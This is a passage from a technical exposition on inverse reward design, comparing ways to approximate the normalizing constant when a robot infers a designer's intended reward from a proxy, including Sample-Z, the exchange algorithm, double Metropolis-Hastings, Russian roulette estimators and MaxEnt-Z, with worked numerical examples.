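This mistake is easy to miss in code. Suppose the designer values reaching the target at 5, which adds 5 to the reward of every route. The exponentials grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the bare term for the grass-averse candidate becomes 3.8. No constant is negative any more and the program runs without an error, but the extra term is now so small that the grass-averse posterior is 0.958, almost the same as without the term.

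The error in the NeurIPS form is harder to notice because the form never produces a negative constant and is correct at β = 1. At β = 2, it gives the grass-averse candidate a posterior of 0.696 instead of 0.856. It also fails the invariance test. Adding the strip of lawn from the earlier example in front of the target, so that every route gains one grass step, lowers the posterior from 0.696 to 0.524. With β included, the posterior stays at 0.856.

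Both of these forms seem to be misprints. All three texts describe the change as including the candidate in the sum, which means adding a term of the same form as the others, and only exp(β w·φ_w) has that form. An implementation based on the proceedings therefore needs the β restored.

### Reusing the observed proxy's behaviour

In an appendix, He and Dragan explain that planning with the candidate's weights w inside the sampler's inner loop slows inference considerably. They therefore keep w in the extra term but multiply it by the feature counts of the *observed proxy*, so the term becomes exp(β w·φ̃). (Their inference uses β = 1, so including β makes no difference.) The program already has φ̃ for the numerator, so the extra term requires no new planning.

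If r is the ratio without the extra term, adding the numerator to the normalizing constant changes the ratio to r/(1 + r), which is below 1 for any planner, optimal or noisy. The grass-averse candidate's ratio falls from 3.89 to 0.796 and the low-cost candidate's falls from 0.168 to 0.144, which gives the grass-averse candidate a posterior of 0.847.

He and Dragan's term limits extreme ratios but can't change the order of the candidates' likelihoods under the sample, because r/(1 + r) increases with r. The candidate term can change that order because it adds a different behaviour for each candidate.

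The extra terms for the three candidates, with the sums they join, are:

| Candidate | Numerator | Sum over B, C, C, C | Candidate term | Observed-proxy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass-averse | 0.0907 | 0.0233 | 0.0907 | 0.0907 |
| Low-cost | 0.3012 | 1.7973 | 0.4493 | 0.3012 |
| Dirt-averse | 0.00007 | 0.6240 | 0.2019 | 0.00007 |

With an optimal planner, the two extra terms are equal whenever the observed behaviour is best under w. Otherwise, the candidate term is larger and counts more heavily against w. This is why the grass-averse posterior is slightly higher with the candidate term (0.856) than with the observed-proxy term (0.847).

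Both terms improve the result for the sample B, C, C, C, but that sample was chosen to show the problem. With the perfectly representative sample A, B, C, C, the plain sum is exactly right and both extra terms make it worse:

| Extra term | Solves for N proxies and T sampler steps | Grass-averse posterior from B, C, C, C | From A, B, C, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N + 1 | 0.959 | 0.815 |
| Candidate term | N + 1 + T | 0.856 | 0.757 |
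| Observed-proxy term | N + 1 | 0.847 | 0.743 |
| Exact constant | | 0.815 | 0.815 |

The extra terms reduce accuracy somewhat when the sample is good, but they prevent a very large error when it is bad. The loss of accuracy is high with only four proxies and falls as N grows.

The observed-proxy term also makes Ẑ(w) the exact constant for a designer who chose from N + 1 proxies, the N sampled ones and the one she wrote. This set is the same for every candidate w. With the candidate term, the set differs slightly between candidates because it includes the designer's ideal proxy under each one, so the estimated likelihoods don't belong to any single set of options.

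But the extra solve can prevent a large error. Suppose all four sampled proxies produce route C, which happens one time in sixteen, and consider a candidate with costs of 0.5 for dirt and 0.8 for grass. A then costs 3.0, B costs 2.6 and C costs 3.2. B is the best route, so a reliable designer with this reward would not have written a proxy that leads to A. But the sample contains no B, and A beats C, so at β = 20 the observed-proxy term gives this candidate a ratio of 0.93, nearly as high as the grass-averse candidate's 1. Under the exact constant, it is about 3,000 times less likely than the grass-averse candidate. The candidate term avoids this error because solving for the candidate's own behaviour finds route B.

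He and Dragan's shortcut is therefore safest when the sample is large enough to contain a good behaviour for most plausible candidates. There is less reason to use it in a small environment where planning is fast.

### Keeping only the candidate term

If Rob draws no proxies at all, only the candidate term remains, and Ẑ(w) is the largest exponential that any behaviour can reach under w. This is the maximum approximation, which Hoegerman and Losey studied for demonstrations. For proxies and an optimal planner, it turns the ratio into

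exp(β w·φ̃) / exp(β w·φ_w) = exp(−β (w·φ_w − w·φ̃))

The quantity in brackets is the regret of Alice's proxy under w, which is the reward Rob loses by following her proxy when w is what she wants. The regret is 0 under the grass-averse candidate, 0.2 under the low-cost candidate, and 4 under the dirt-averse candidate. Rob solves one planning problem per candidate and doesn't need to choose a distribution over proxies.

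The maximum approximation doesn't account for how many proxies would have led to good behaviour. Under the low-cost reward, all three routes are about equally good, and the true constant is 92% of its largest exponential. Under the grass-averse reward, three quarters of the proxy space leads to routes much worse than A, and the true constant is only 31% of its largest exponential. Replacing both constants with their maxima hides that a grass-averse Alice had to pick her proxy more carefully to get A.

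The approximation gives the exact posterior whenever the true constant is the same fraction of its maximum for every candidate that matters. This happens at both ends of the range of β. At β = 0 the fraction is 1 for all candidates. As β goes to infinity, it tends to 0.25 for every candidate that makes A the single best route, and the other candidates drop out. The error is largest in between:

| β | Grass-averse, maximum approximation | Grass-averse, exact |
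|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.994 |

Ties are an exception. A and B tie under the candidate with costs of 0.3 and 0.6. This candidate has no regret, so the maximum approximation gives it the same likelihood as the grass-averse candidate at every β. However, its exact likelihood approaches half that of the grass-averse candidate as β grows.

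Sample-Z with the candidate term also behaves well at high β. If m of the sampled proxies produce A, the ratio tends to 1/(1 + m) for every candidate that makes A the single best route, and to zero for every candidate that makes another route strictly better. Apart from ties, Rob reaches the correct limit whichever proxies he draws. Without an extra term, he reaches it only if the sample includes A and every route that could rule out a wrong candidate. If A is missing, the ratios for the candidates that favour A grow at different rates, and a larger β concentrates the posterior on the candidate under which A beats the *sampled* routes by the widest margin.

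## The error of a sampled constant, and samplers that avoid it

With no extra term, Sample-Z estimates Z̃(w) by averaging exp(β w·φ_i) over N sampled proxies. This estimate, Ẑ(w), is unbiased, so its average over possible samples equals the true constant. But the posterior divides by the constant, and the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is biased. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the reciprocal is 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of 1.

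### Why the reciprocal is too large on average

Write the estimate as Ẑ = Z̃(1 + δ), where δ is a relative error that averages zero. Then

1/Ẑ = (1/Z̃)(1 − δ + δ² − …)

Averaging removes the term in δ but not the term in δ², which can't be negative. To this order, the average of 1/Ẑ exceeds 1/Z̃ by a fraction Var(Ẑ)/Z̃². With N independent draws this fraction is V/N, where V is the relative variance of a single draw:

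V = Σ_k μ_k exp(2β w·φ_k) / Z̃(w)² − 1

For the three candidates of the running example at β = 2, a sample of 100 proxies gives:

| Candidate | V | Average excess in 1/Ẑ | Typical error of Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass-averse | 1.72 | 1.7% | 13% |
| Low-cost | 0.024 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| Dirt-averse | 0.84 | 0.8% | 9% |

The excess differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel in the posterior. It is larger for rewards that differ sharply between routes, because their exponentials vary more. Multiplying each candidate's likelihood by its average excess raises the posterior probability of the grass-averse candidate from 0.815 to 0.818.

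The random error in any one sample matters more than the bias. A sample of 100 proxies contains, on average, 25 that produce route A. A sample with 21, 26 and 53 proxies for routes A, B and C gives a grass-averse posterior of 0.836, and one with 29, 24 and 47 gives 0.795. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and the bias in proportion to 1/N, so the bias is smaller when the sample is large enough for the formula to hold.

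### Good behaviour that few proxies produce

The relative variance V grows with β, which is high when the designer is reliable. At high β, the best behaviour's exponential dominates the constant, and draws that miss that behaviour contribute almost nothing. If a draw hits the best behaviour with probability μ, V tends to (1 − μ)/μ as β grows.

| β | V, grass-averse | V, low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.007 |
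| 2 | 1.72 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 3 | 0.33 |

The low-cost candidate has a lower limit because routes B and C tie for best under that candidate and together cover three quarters of the proxy space.

A sample misses behaviour k altogether with probability (1 − μ_k)^N. To keep that probability below 5%, N has to be about 3/μ_k:

| Share of the behaviour | Proxies needed |
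|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

Shares as small as the last one arise easily. If a good behaviour requires the right sign on each of 20 weights, and the proxy space treats both signs as equally likely, about one proxy in a million produces it. Three million planning solves at one second each take 35 days. Missing a rare behaviour does the most harm when the behaviour is good, because one that is bad under every plausible reward has an exponential that adds little to the constant.

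The formula for the bias also fails when N is too small for the shares involved. With ten proxies at β = 5, it predicts that 1/Ẑ averages 1.29 times 1/Z̃ for the grass-averse candidate, but the true average is about 9.5 times 1/Z̃. More than half of that average comes from the one sample in a thousand in which all ten proxies produce route C, the worst route under this reward. The candidate term and the observed-proxy term both prevent this.

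### Keeping one sample or drawing new ones

If Rob draws N proxies once and uses them for the whole Markov chain, his estimate Ẑ(w) is, up to a common factor, the exact constant for a designer who could choose only among those N proxies. The chain therefore samples the exact posterior for that designer. Running it longer brings Rob closer to that posterior but doesn't reduce the error from using only N proxies, and the usual convergence checks won't reveal this error.

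He can measure it by drawing a second sample, which takes another N solves, and comparing the two posteriors. He can also resample the stored feature counts with replacement and repeat the inference, which requires no planning. Resampling shows how much the posterior depends on which samples happened to be drawn, but it can't reveal a route that the original sample missed.

The chain can instead draw a fresh sample of proxies for each candidate it proposes. If it keeps the estimate for its current candidate until it moves, it samples a posterior in which the average of 1/Ẑ(w) replaces 1/Z̃(w), so the bias enters in full. With 100 proxies per step at β = 2, the grass-averse posterior is 0.818, as computed above. With ten proxies at β = 5, it is 0.988 instead of 0.900. Such a chain also tends to get stuck. If the ten proxies drawn for the grass-averse candidate all produce C, its ratio is about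 22,000 instead of 3.9, and the chain stays at that candidate for tens of thousands of steps.

Redrawing both estimates at every step stops the chain from sticking but changes its target distribution again. The new error is tiny for the grass-averse and low-cost candidates. The probability of a move from grass-averse to low-cost is proportional to Ẑ(grass-averse)/Ẑ(low-cost), so the noisy estimate is in the numerator and its errors average out, and the reverse move always succeeds. The error is larger for other pairs of candidates. Murray and colleagues, who had earlier tried several such approximations, warn that these methods sometimes give useful results but leave the chain with the wrong long-run distribution. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) bounds the distance between a chain with approximate transition rules and the corresponding exact chain.

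### Errors that multiply across environments

In their first user study, Ratner and colleagues had people write a separate proxy for each of five grid worlds, so their likelihood contains five estimated constants. They also multiply five likelihoods in one of their baselines, where the designer wrote a single proxy for all the environments.

Suppose there are five environments like Rob's, and the typical error in each grass-averse constant is 13%. If the samples are independent, the errors partly offset one another, and the product of the five constants is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. If the program solves the same 100 proxies in every environment and the environments are alike, the errors are all in the same direction and the factor is about 1.9.

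This error matters little for candidates that are far apart, because the exact odds also multiply. The odds of grass-averse over low-cost grow from 4.4 with one environment to about 1,700 with five, and a factor of two can't reverse them. The error matters more among candidates that are close together. As environments accumulate, the exact posterior narrows. With independent samples, the error in the estimated centre shrinks at the same rate. With one shared sample and similar environments, the centre stays off by the same amount while the posterior narrows around it, so Rob becomes confident of a slightly wrong answer.

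When a designer writes one proxy for all environments, as in the method of He and Dragan, there is only one constant to estimate, but the estimate is noisier. Using five identical copies of the three-route environment is equivalent to raising β from 2 to 10, which increases V for the grass-averse candidate from 1.7 to 3.0. Using different environments increases V further, because fewer proxies produce good behavior in all of them.

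### The exchange algorithm

Statisticians have found ways to sample a doubly intractable posterior without the constant. The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues does so with one simulated observation per step. For reward design, the observation is a proxy that an imaginary designer writes:

1. Propose a new candidate w′.
2. Draw a proxy u from the designer model at w′, so that u has probability exp(β w′·φ_u)/Z̃(w′).
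3. Move to w′ with probability a, or with certainty if a exceeds one, where

a = [P(w′)/P(w)] × exp(β (w′ − w)·(φ̃ − φ_u))

This formula assumes linear rewards and symmetric proposals. The part containing φ_u equals exp(β w·φ_u)/exp(β w′·φ_u), and its average over draws of u is exactly Z̃(w)/Z̃(w′), the ratio that a standard sampler can't compute. Murray and colleagues prove that using this estimate gives a correct chain, which unbiasedness alone would not guarantee.

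In the running example, suppose Rob is at the grass-averse candidate and proposes the low-cost one. A low-cost designer writes a proxy for A, B or C with probabilities 0.183, 0.272 and 0.545. The corresponding values of a are 1, 0.135 and 0.012, so the move succeeds with probability 0.226 on average. The reverse move always succeeds. The chain therefore spends 1/0.226 = 4.42 times as long at grass-averse as at low-cost, which matches the exact odds.

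Step 2 is difficult because it requires an exact draw. Haran and colleagues say that exact draws are impossible or too slow for most models of interest, and none of their three test problems allowed them. In reward design with an optimal planner, rejection sampling can produce them. Rob first plans for w′, which gives the best achievable reward w′·φ_{w′}. He then draws proxies from the proxy space, plans for each one, and keeps it with probability exp(β (w′·φ_u − w′·φ_{w′})). The first proxy he keeps is an exact draw.

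Each discarded proxy requires a planning solve. The chance of keeping a proxy equals Z̃(w′) divided by the largest exponential in Z̃(w′), which is 31% for the grass-averse candidate and 92% for the low-cost one. A step that proposes the grass-averse candidate therefore takes 4.2 solves on average, including the solve for w′. If β is large and the best behaviour has a share of one in a thousand, a step takes about a thousand solves.

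*Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) belongs to a line of work that would use these keep-or-discard decisions directly. A Bernoulli factory combines flips of coins with unknown probabilities into a single flip with the probability the sampler needs. Here each flip would again require one solve.

Drawing u from a stored pool of solved proxies does not help either. It would give the posterior for a designer who could choose only from that pool, and Sample-Z already computes that posterior by summing the exponentials over the pool.

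Murray and colleagues also tried adding intermediate steps that make the simulated observation more plausible under the current candidate. On a 10 × 30 Ising lattice, adding one step to the exchange algorithm justified the extra computation, but adding more did not. Each step would require Rob to plan for another proxy.

### Double Metropolis-Hastings

Liang's 2010 double Metropolis-Hastings algorithm replaces the exact draw with the last state of a second Markov chain. For Rob, this inner chain could start at Alice's proxy. Each inner step proposes a new proxy, plans for it, and moves there with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the resulting behaviour is under w′. After m inner steps, the program uses the last proxy as u. The outer chain then moves or stays by the exchange algorithm's rule.

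If the inner chain is too short, u is still close to Alice's own proxy. In the extreme case of no inner steps, φ_u equals φ̃, the exponential in a equals one, and the sampler returns the prior. For the three equally likely candidates at β = 2, with inner proposals drawn from the whole unit square, the result is:

| Inner steps m | Grass-averse posterior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 0.773 |
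| 3 | 0.805 |
| 5 | 0.815 |
| Exact | 0.815 |

With one inner step, even the dirt-averse candidate gets a posterior of 0.11, although its exact posterior is 0.0002. A quarter of the time, the inner chain proposes another proxy for route A, and the program treats that proxy as one a dirt-averse designer would plausibly write.

Five steps are enough here because every route is common. There is little to guide the choice of m in harder problems. Haran and colleagues note that the theory requires the lengths of both chains to grow together, so the algorithm has no guarantee at any practical length. They used a diagnostic that compares the slope and curvature of the log posterior across the samples. On a 30 × 30 grid of four colours, 100 inner updates were enough to pass the diagnostic, but 80 were not. For a network of marriages among 16 Florentine families, three were enough. The diagnostic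 was impractical for a questionnaire with 316 respondents and 78 parameters, so they used a rule of thumb of ten updates per respondent.

Those updates took little time. The marriage network needed 200,000 outer steps with three inner updates each, and the whole run took 1.6 minutes. If each inner update had required a one-second planning solve, the run would have taken a week.

A modeller can check the method on a problem small enough to solve exactly. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) does this for double Metropolis-Hastings and other methods, computing the constant by full enumeration for networks of up to ten variables. With ten variables of four categories each, the sum has about a million terms. The equivalent check for written rewards uses a training environment with few enough behaviours to list.

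### Four approximations compared on demonstrations

Hoegerman and Losey brought double Metropolis-Hastings to reward learning and compared it with ignoring the constant, estimating it by sampling, and replacing it with its largest exponential term. They studied learning from demonstrations and physical corrections rather than written rewards, so each inner step only changes a trajectory slightly and adds up its reward, without any planning.

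They simulated robot arms in three tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Each task had two reward features and 100 simulated people with random true rewards, who each gave three demonstrations. They ran the comparison at β = 5 and β = 25, because preliminary runs showed that people with β below this range acted almost at random and people with β above it always chose the best trajectory. They measured the distance between the true weights and the robot's average estimate.

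Ignoring the constant gave the largest error in every task, and double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest at both values of β. In the pushing task at β = 5, its advantage over each of the other three methods was statistically significant.

In a second study, ten people watched the motion they were supposed to teach a robot arm, then physically corrected the arm in three tasks. The robot learned better when it modelled each correction as building on the previous ones. With that model, double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error and regret than each alternative.

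These results are good evidence that how a robot handles the constant affects what it learns, but weaker evidence about which method to use for written rewards. One reason is that the simulated people followed exactly the choice model that the robot assumed. Another is that double Metropolis-Hastings took only 20% longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of steps on the cup example, and the difference would be larger if every inner step required a planning solve.

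Hoegerman and Losey's printed algorithm also has a flaw that matters to anyone adapting it. With three independent demonstrations, the posterior contains the cube of the constant, so an exact exchange step needs three simulated trajectories. Their algorithm draws one and counts it three times. Because the average of a cube is not the cube of the average, the constants don't cancel correctly, however long the inner chain runs.

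Reusing one draw for several proxies can change the posterior substantially. Suppose Alice writes three independent proxies for three copies of Rob's environment, and each produces route A. The exact posterior probability of grass-averse is 0.989, but a chain that counts one exact draw three times gives 0.845. A low-cost designer writes a proxy for A 18% of the time, and whenever the single draw is such a proxy, the move to low-cost succeeds. Three separate draws would all produce A less than 1% of the time. Hoegerman and Losey compared the algorithms as they ran them, so the measured ranking of the four methods still stands, but an implementation for several proxies should draw a separate u for each one.

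### Unbiased reciprocals by Russian roulette

Pseudo-marginal methods keep the fresh sample and remove the bias. They run an ordinary Markov chain with an estimate of the likelihood in place of the likelihood itself, and keep the current candidate's estimate until the chain moves. If the estimate is positive and unbiased, the chain samples the exact posterior. The problem is to find an unbiased estimate of 1/Z̃(w), since inverting an unbiased Ẑ(w) does not give one. Lyne, Girolami and colleagues (2013), in *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods*, solve it by writing the reciprocal as an infinite series. For any c larger than Z̃,

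1/Z̃ = (1/c) [1 + (1 − Z̃/c) + (1 − Z̃/c)² + …]

Each power is a product of identical factors. Replacing the Z̃ in each factor with its own independent estimate leaves the average of the product unchanged. To avoid computing infinitely many terms, the program randomly stops or continues after each term, and divides each term it computes by the probability of having reached it. This method, the Russian roulette of the title, also leaves the average unchanged.

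In most applications the weak point is c. Lyne and colleagues had only a very loose upper bound for the Ising model, which would have made the series converge too slowly, so they used a different series whose estimates can be negative. On a 10 × 10 lattice, about 5% of the estimates were negative. They ran the chain on the estimates' absolute values and used the signs as weights when averaging the results. The posterior mean was 0.2004, compared with 0.2008 from a chain that computed the constant exactly.

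These estimates took a lot of computation. The starting estimate at each step required moving 100 samples through 100 intermediate distributions, and each later term in the series doubled both numbers. If every update required planning for a new proxy, one step of Rob's chain would take at least 10,000 solves.

Rob doesn't need that machinery if his planner is optimal. Solving once for the candidate w gives c = exp(β w·φ_w), an upper bound on every exponential in the constant. Each factor can then use a single sampled proxy as its estimate, and no factor can be negative, so the sign problem disappears. Lyne and colleagues recommend continuing with a probability of about 1 − Z̃/c, which Rob can estimate from a pilot run. The expected number of solves per step, including the one for c, is then c/Z̃(w). This is 3.2 for the grass-averse candidate and 1.1 for the low-cost one, and it grows to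 1/μ when β is large and the best behaviour has share μ.

### What the same planning would buy in a fixed sample

For a chain of 100,000 steps whose proposals are about as demanding as the grass-averse candidate, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Solves | Posterior it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-Z, 1,000 fixed proxies | 1,001 | Exact for a designer limited to those proxies |
| Sample-Z, 100 new proxies per step | 10 million | Distorted |
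| Exchange with rejection sampling | about 420,000 | Exact |
| Double Metropolis-Hastings, 5 inner steps | 500,000 | Approximate |
| Russian roulette | about 320,000 | Exact |

At one second per solve, the fixed sample takes 17 minutes and the exchange algorithm takes almost five days. But Rob could use the same 420,000 solves to draw a fixed sample of 420,000 proxies. The typical error of his grass-averse constant would then be 0.2%, which is smaller than the error a chain of 100,000 steps usually has. The same holds for rarer behaviours. The exchange algorithm with rejection sampling needs about 1/μ solves at every step, whereas a fixed sample needs a few times 1/μ in total to find the behaviour at all. If the fixed sample uses as many solves as the whole exchange algorithm, its relative error falls to about one over the square root of the number of steps.

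A fixed sample has this advantage because Rob can reuse every solve, whereas the samplers designed for doubly intractable posteriors discard their simulated observations after one step.

Double Metropolis-Hastings could still be the better choice when good proxies are extremely rare. Independent draws from the proxy space would almost never include one, but an inner chain that starts from Alice's proxy and changes a few weights at a time might reach one in a few hundred steps. Whether it does depends on how behaviour changes with the weights. With an optimal planner, small changes in the weights often leave the behaviour the same, so nothing guides the inner chain toward good proxies.

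*Conjugate Generalized Bayesian Inference for Discrete Doubly Intractable Problems* (2025) reports a method 10 to 6,000 times as fast as the best existing samplers. The speedup comes from replacing the Bayesian posterior with a generalized one that has a convenient form. The method covers discrete data, such as counts and grids of colours, but Alice's proxy weights are continuous, so it doesn't apply to them directly.

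*Error bounds for simultaneous Wasserstein contractive adaptive increasingly rare MCMC* (2026) is closer to Rob's problem. It studies chains that revise their transition rule at longer and longer intervals. It gives error bounds and analyzes the computation required for likelihoods whose constant is an average over a fixed distribution, as Z̃(w) is. Rob could apply this by starting with a few hundred solved proxies and adding more at longer and longer intervals. Between additions, his chain would sample the posterior for a designer limited to the proxies solved so far, and each addition would reuse all the planning already done.

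## Replacing proxies with trajectories: the maximum-entropy approximation

Sample-Z and the samplers for doubly intractable posteriors all have to plan for proxies that Alice didn't write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proposed MaxEnt-Z, an approximation that doesn't sample any proxies. It compares the behaviour from Alice's proxy with every trajectory Rob could follow in the training environment. Its normalizing constant comes from inverse reinforcement learning.

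### The maximum-entropy distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn what drivers care about from the routes they take. Many distributions over routes have the same average feature counts as the observed ones. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability as evenly as the feature counts allow. If every action has a certain outcome, that distribution is

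P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ′)) dξ′

with the integral running over all trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory e times as likely. Under the grass-averse reward, routes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.631, 0.284 and 0.085. The noisy planner of the 2017 model follows this same distribution.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips they had not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route.

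### Pretending to have seen β demonstrations

Suppose Alice had demonstrated n trajectories, each drawn independently from this distribution, and their average feature counts were φ̃. The likelihood of the whole set is the product of n probabilities:

exp(n w·φ̃) / (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)ⁿ

The numerator has the same form as the one in inverse reward design, with n in place of β. Setting n = β gives MaxEnt-Z:

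Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the inference in the same terms. Rob plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment and computes the feature counts φ̃. He then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if he had received β demonstrations with those feature counts. The more he trusts Alice as a reward designer, the larger β is. The formula also works when β isn't a whole number.

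In the three-route example at β = 2, Rob adds up three exponentials for each candidate and squares the sum:

| Candidate | Numerator | Sum over routes | Z(w) | Ratio | MaxEnt-Z posterior | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass-averse | 0.0907 | 0.477 | 0.228 | 0.398 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Low-cost | 0.3012 | 1.889 | 3.570 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.184 |
| Dirt-averse | 0.00007 | 0.593 | 0.352 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

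MaxEnt-Z keeps the calibration of the exact constant. If every trajectory gains the same features φ₀, the integral is multiplied by exp(w·φ₀), and raising it to the power β turns that factor into exp(β w·φ₀). The numerator is multiplied by the same factor, so the factors cancel. Adding a strip of lawn in front of the target therefore leaves the grass-averse posterior at 0.825.

### Summing a million trajectories in 20 steps

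Listing the trajectories is hopeless in all but the smallest environments, because their number grows exponentially with the horizon. Soft value iteration computes the same sum without listing them. It works backwards from the horizon, where V = 0, and updates each state s using

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Ordinary value iteration would take the largest Q at each state, whereas soft value iteration takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. When the sweep reaches the starting state, V(start) is the logarithm of the sum over all trajectories, so log Z(w) = β V(start). *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a version for discounted rewards with no horizon, which repeats the update until V converges.

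For example, a corridor two cells wide and 20 steps long has 2²⁰ trajectories, slightly more than a million, because at each step Rob moves forward onto either a dirt cell or a grass cell. Under the grass-averse reward, each step of the backward recursion adds log(e^−0.2 + e^−0.8) = 0.237 to V, so after 20 steps V(start) is 4.75. The sum over trajectories is e^4.75, about 116.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the computation for demonstrations of different lengths. A straightforward version takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length. They make it linear by adding a dummy state that pads shorter trajectories to that length.

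In a small environment, a backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary planning solve, but its result is valid only for one w. A new candidate w changes the value of every trajectory, and the program doesn't store the trajectories separately, so it has to run the pass again. A chain of 100,000 steps therefore needs about 100,000 backward passes, which is about as much planning as Sample-Z with the candidate term and far more than plain Sample-Z, which reuses its stored feature counts.

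The formula contains no transition probabilities, so it suits deterministic environments. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its transitions, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with V = 0 or one with V = −10. The 2008 model values this action at log(0.5 + 0.5e^−10), or about −0.7, which makes it about ten times as likely as a safe action worth −3.

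Gleave and Toyer recommend an alternative, maximum causal entropy, which uses the average of V over the possible next states. The risky action is then worth −5, and the safe one is about seven times as likely. Rob can still use β V(start) as the logarithm of his constant. The two versions agree in environments without randomness.

### Trajectories that no proxy would produce

With an optimal planner, the exact constant includes only trajectories that are optimal under some proxy, while MaxEnt-Z includes every trajectory. Suppose the training environment also offers ten detours, each with four dirt steps and two grass steps. Route B has two of each, so Rob never takes a detour under a proxy with a positive dirt penalty. The shares of A, B and C therefore don't change, and the exact grass-averse posterior stays at 0.815.

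Under MaxEnt-Z it rises from 0.825 to 0.894. A detour costs 0.6 under the low-cost reward, the same as route A, so the ten detours raise that candidate's sum nearly fourfold, from 1.89 to 7.38. Under the grass-averse reward a detour costs 2.4, twice as much as A, and the sum grows less than threefold. Alice's choice now looks like stronger evidence against the low-cost reward, although she could not have chosen a detour.

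The error can also go the other way. If the dirt path is wide enough for three parallel tracks, route A becomes three trajectories with identical features. The extra copies add most to the sum for the candidate that assigns A the highest reward, and the grass-averse posterior falls to 0.696.

Statisticians who study choice call this the duplicates problem, and it affects models of human behaviour too. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed people a grid with one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the original one there and equally long. Based on the first result, the exponential model predicts that 23% of the second group would choose the left, but 41% did.

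Bobu and colleagues instead divide each trajectory's exponential by the density of trajectories with similar features, so that a cluster of near-copies counts roughly as one option. Rob could similarly count trajectories with identical features only once. The parallel tracks would then no longer affect the posterior, which would return to 0.825. The ten detours would count as one, giving a posterior of 0.847, which is much closer to the exact answer than 0.894, though the sum would still include a detour that doesn't belong in it.

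Aimless trajectories can also outweigh the sensible ones in the sum. Suppose Rob can step from the start onto any of four neighbouring dirt cells and back, as often as he likes, before he sets off. Each loop lowers the return by 0.4 under the grass-averse reward. An extra loop multiplies the number of trajectories by 4 and the exponentiated return of each by e^−0.4 = 0.67, so their contribution grows by a factor of 2.7. Without a horizon, the sum is infinite. A horizon makes it finite, but the posterior then depends on how long Rob could have wandered about. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum can be infinite even when every reward is negative. For their taxi data, they summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, mainly for speed and partly to limit cycles.

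Extra trajectories can also change Rob's beliefs about terrain that he never crosses under any of Alice's proxies. Suppose each of the ten detours includes one step of sand, which has no weight in her proxy space. The exact posterior leaves the sand weight at its prior, because Rob crosses no sand under any proxy. Under MaxEnt-Z at β = 2, a grass-averse reward with a sand penalty of 2 becomes about five times as likely as the same reward with no sand penalty, because Rob treats the absence of sand from φ̃ as if a demonstrator had passed up ten chances to cross it.

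### A better designer becomes a larger dataset

MaxEnt-Z turns β from a measure of Alice's reliability into a sample size and fixes the imaginary demonstrator's reliability at 1, so its constant is an integral raised to the power β. Hoegerman and Losey instead model a single demonstration from a person with reliability β, which puts β inside the exponential in their constant, ∫ exp(β w·φ(ξ)) dξ.

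| β | Exact, optimal planner | MaxEnt-Z | β inside the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.723 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.863 |
| 20 | 0.994 | above 0.9999 | 0.991 |

The last column shows what the exact constant would give if each route had an equal share of the proxy space. At β = 1, the position of β makes no difference, and the whole error of MaxEnt-Z comes from counting the routes equally. At β = 2, equal counting lowers the grass-averse posterior from 0.815 to 0.765, and the outer power raises it to 0.825. The close agreement with the exact answer is therefore a coincidence of two errors that nearly cancel, and it has disappeared by β = 5.

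The outer power does more harm when two candidates agree about which route is best. One example is the grass-averse reward and a version that halves both its penalties, to 0.1 for dirt and 0.4 for grass. Route A is best under both, so a perfectly reliable Alice would write a proxy for A in either case, and Rob should learn nothing about which reward she has in mind. As β rises from 2 to 20, the exact odds accordingly fall from 1.39 to almost exactly 1, but the MaxEnt-Z odds grow from 1.65 to about 154. A demonstrator with the halved penalties would take A only 49% of the time, compared with 63% for the grass-averse one, so 20 imaginary trips along A are strong evidence for the larger penalties.

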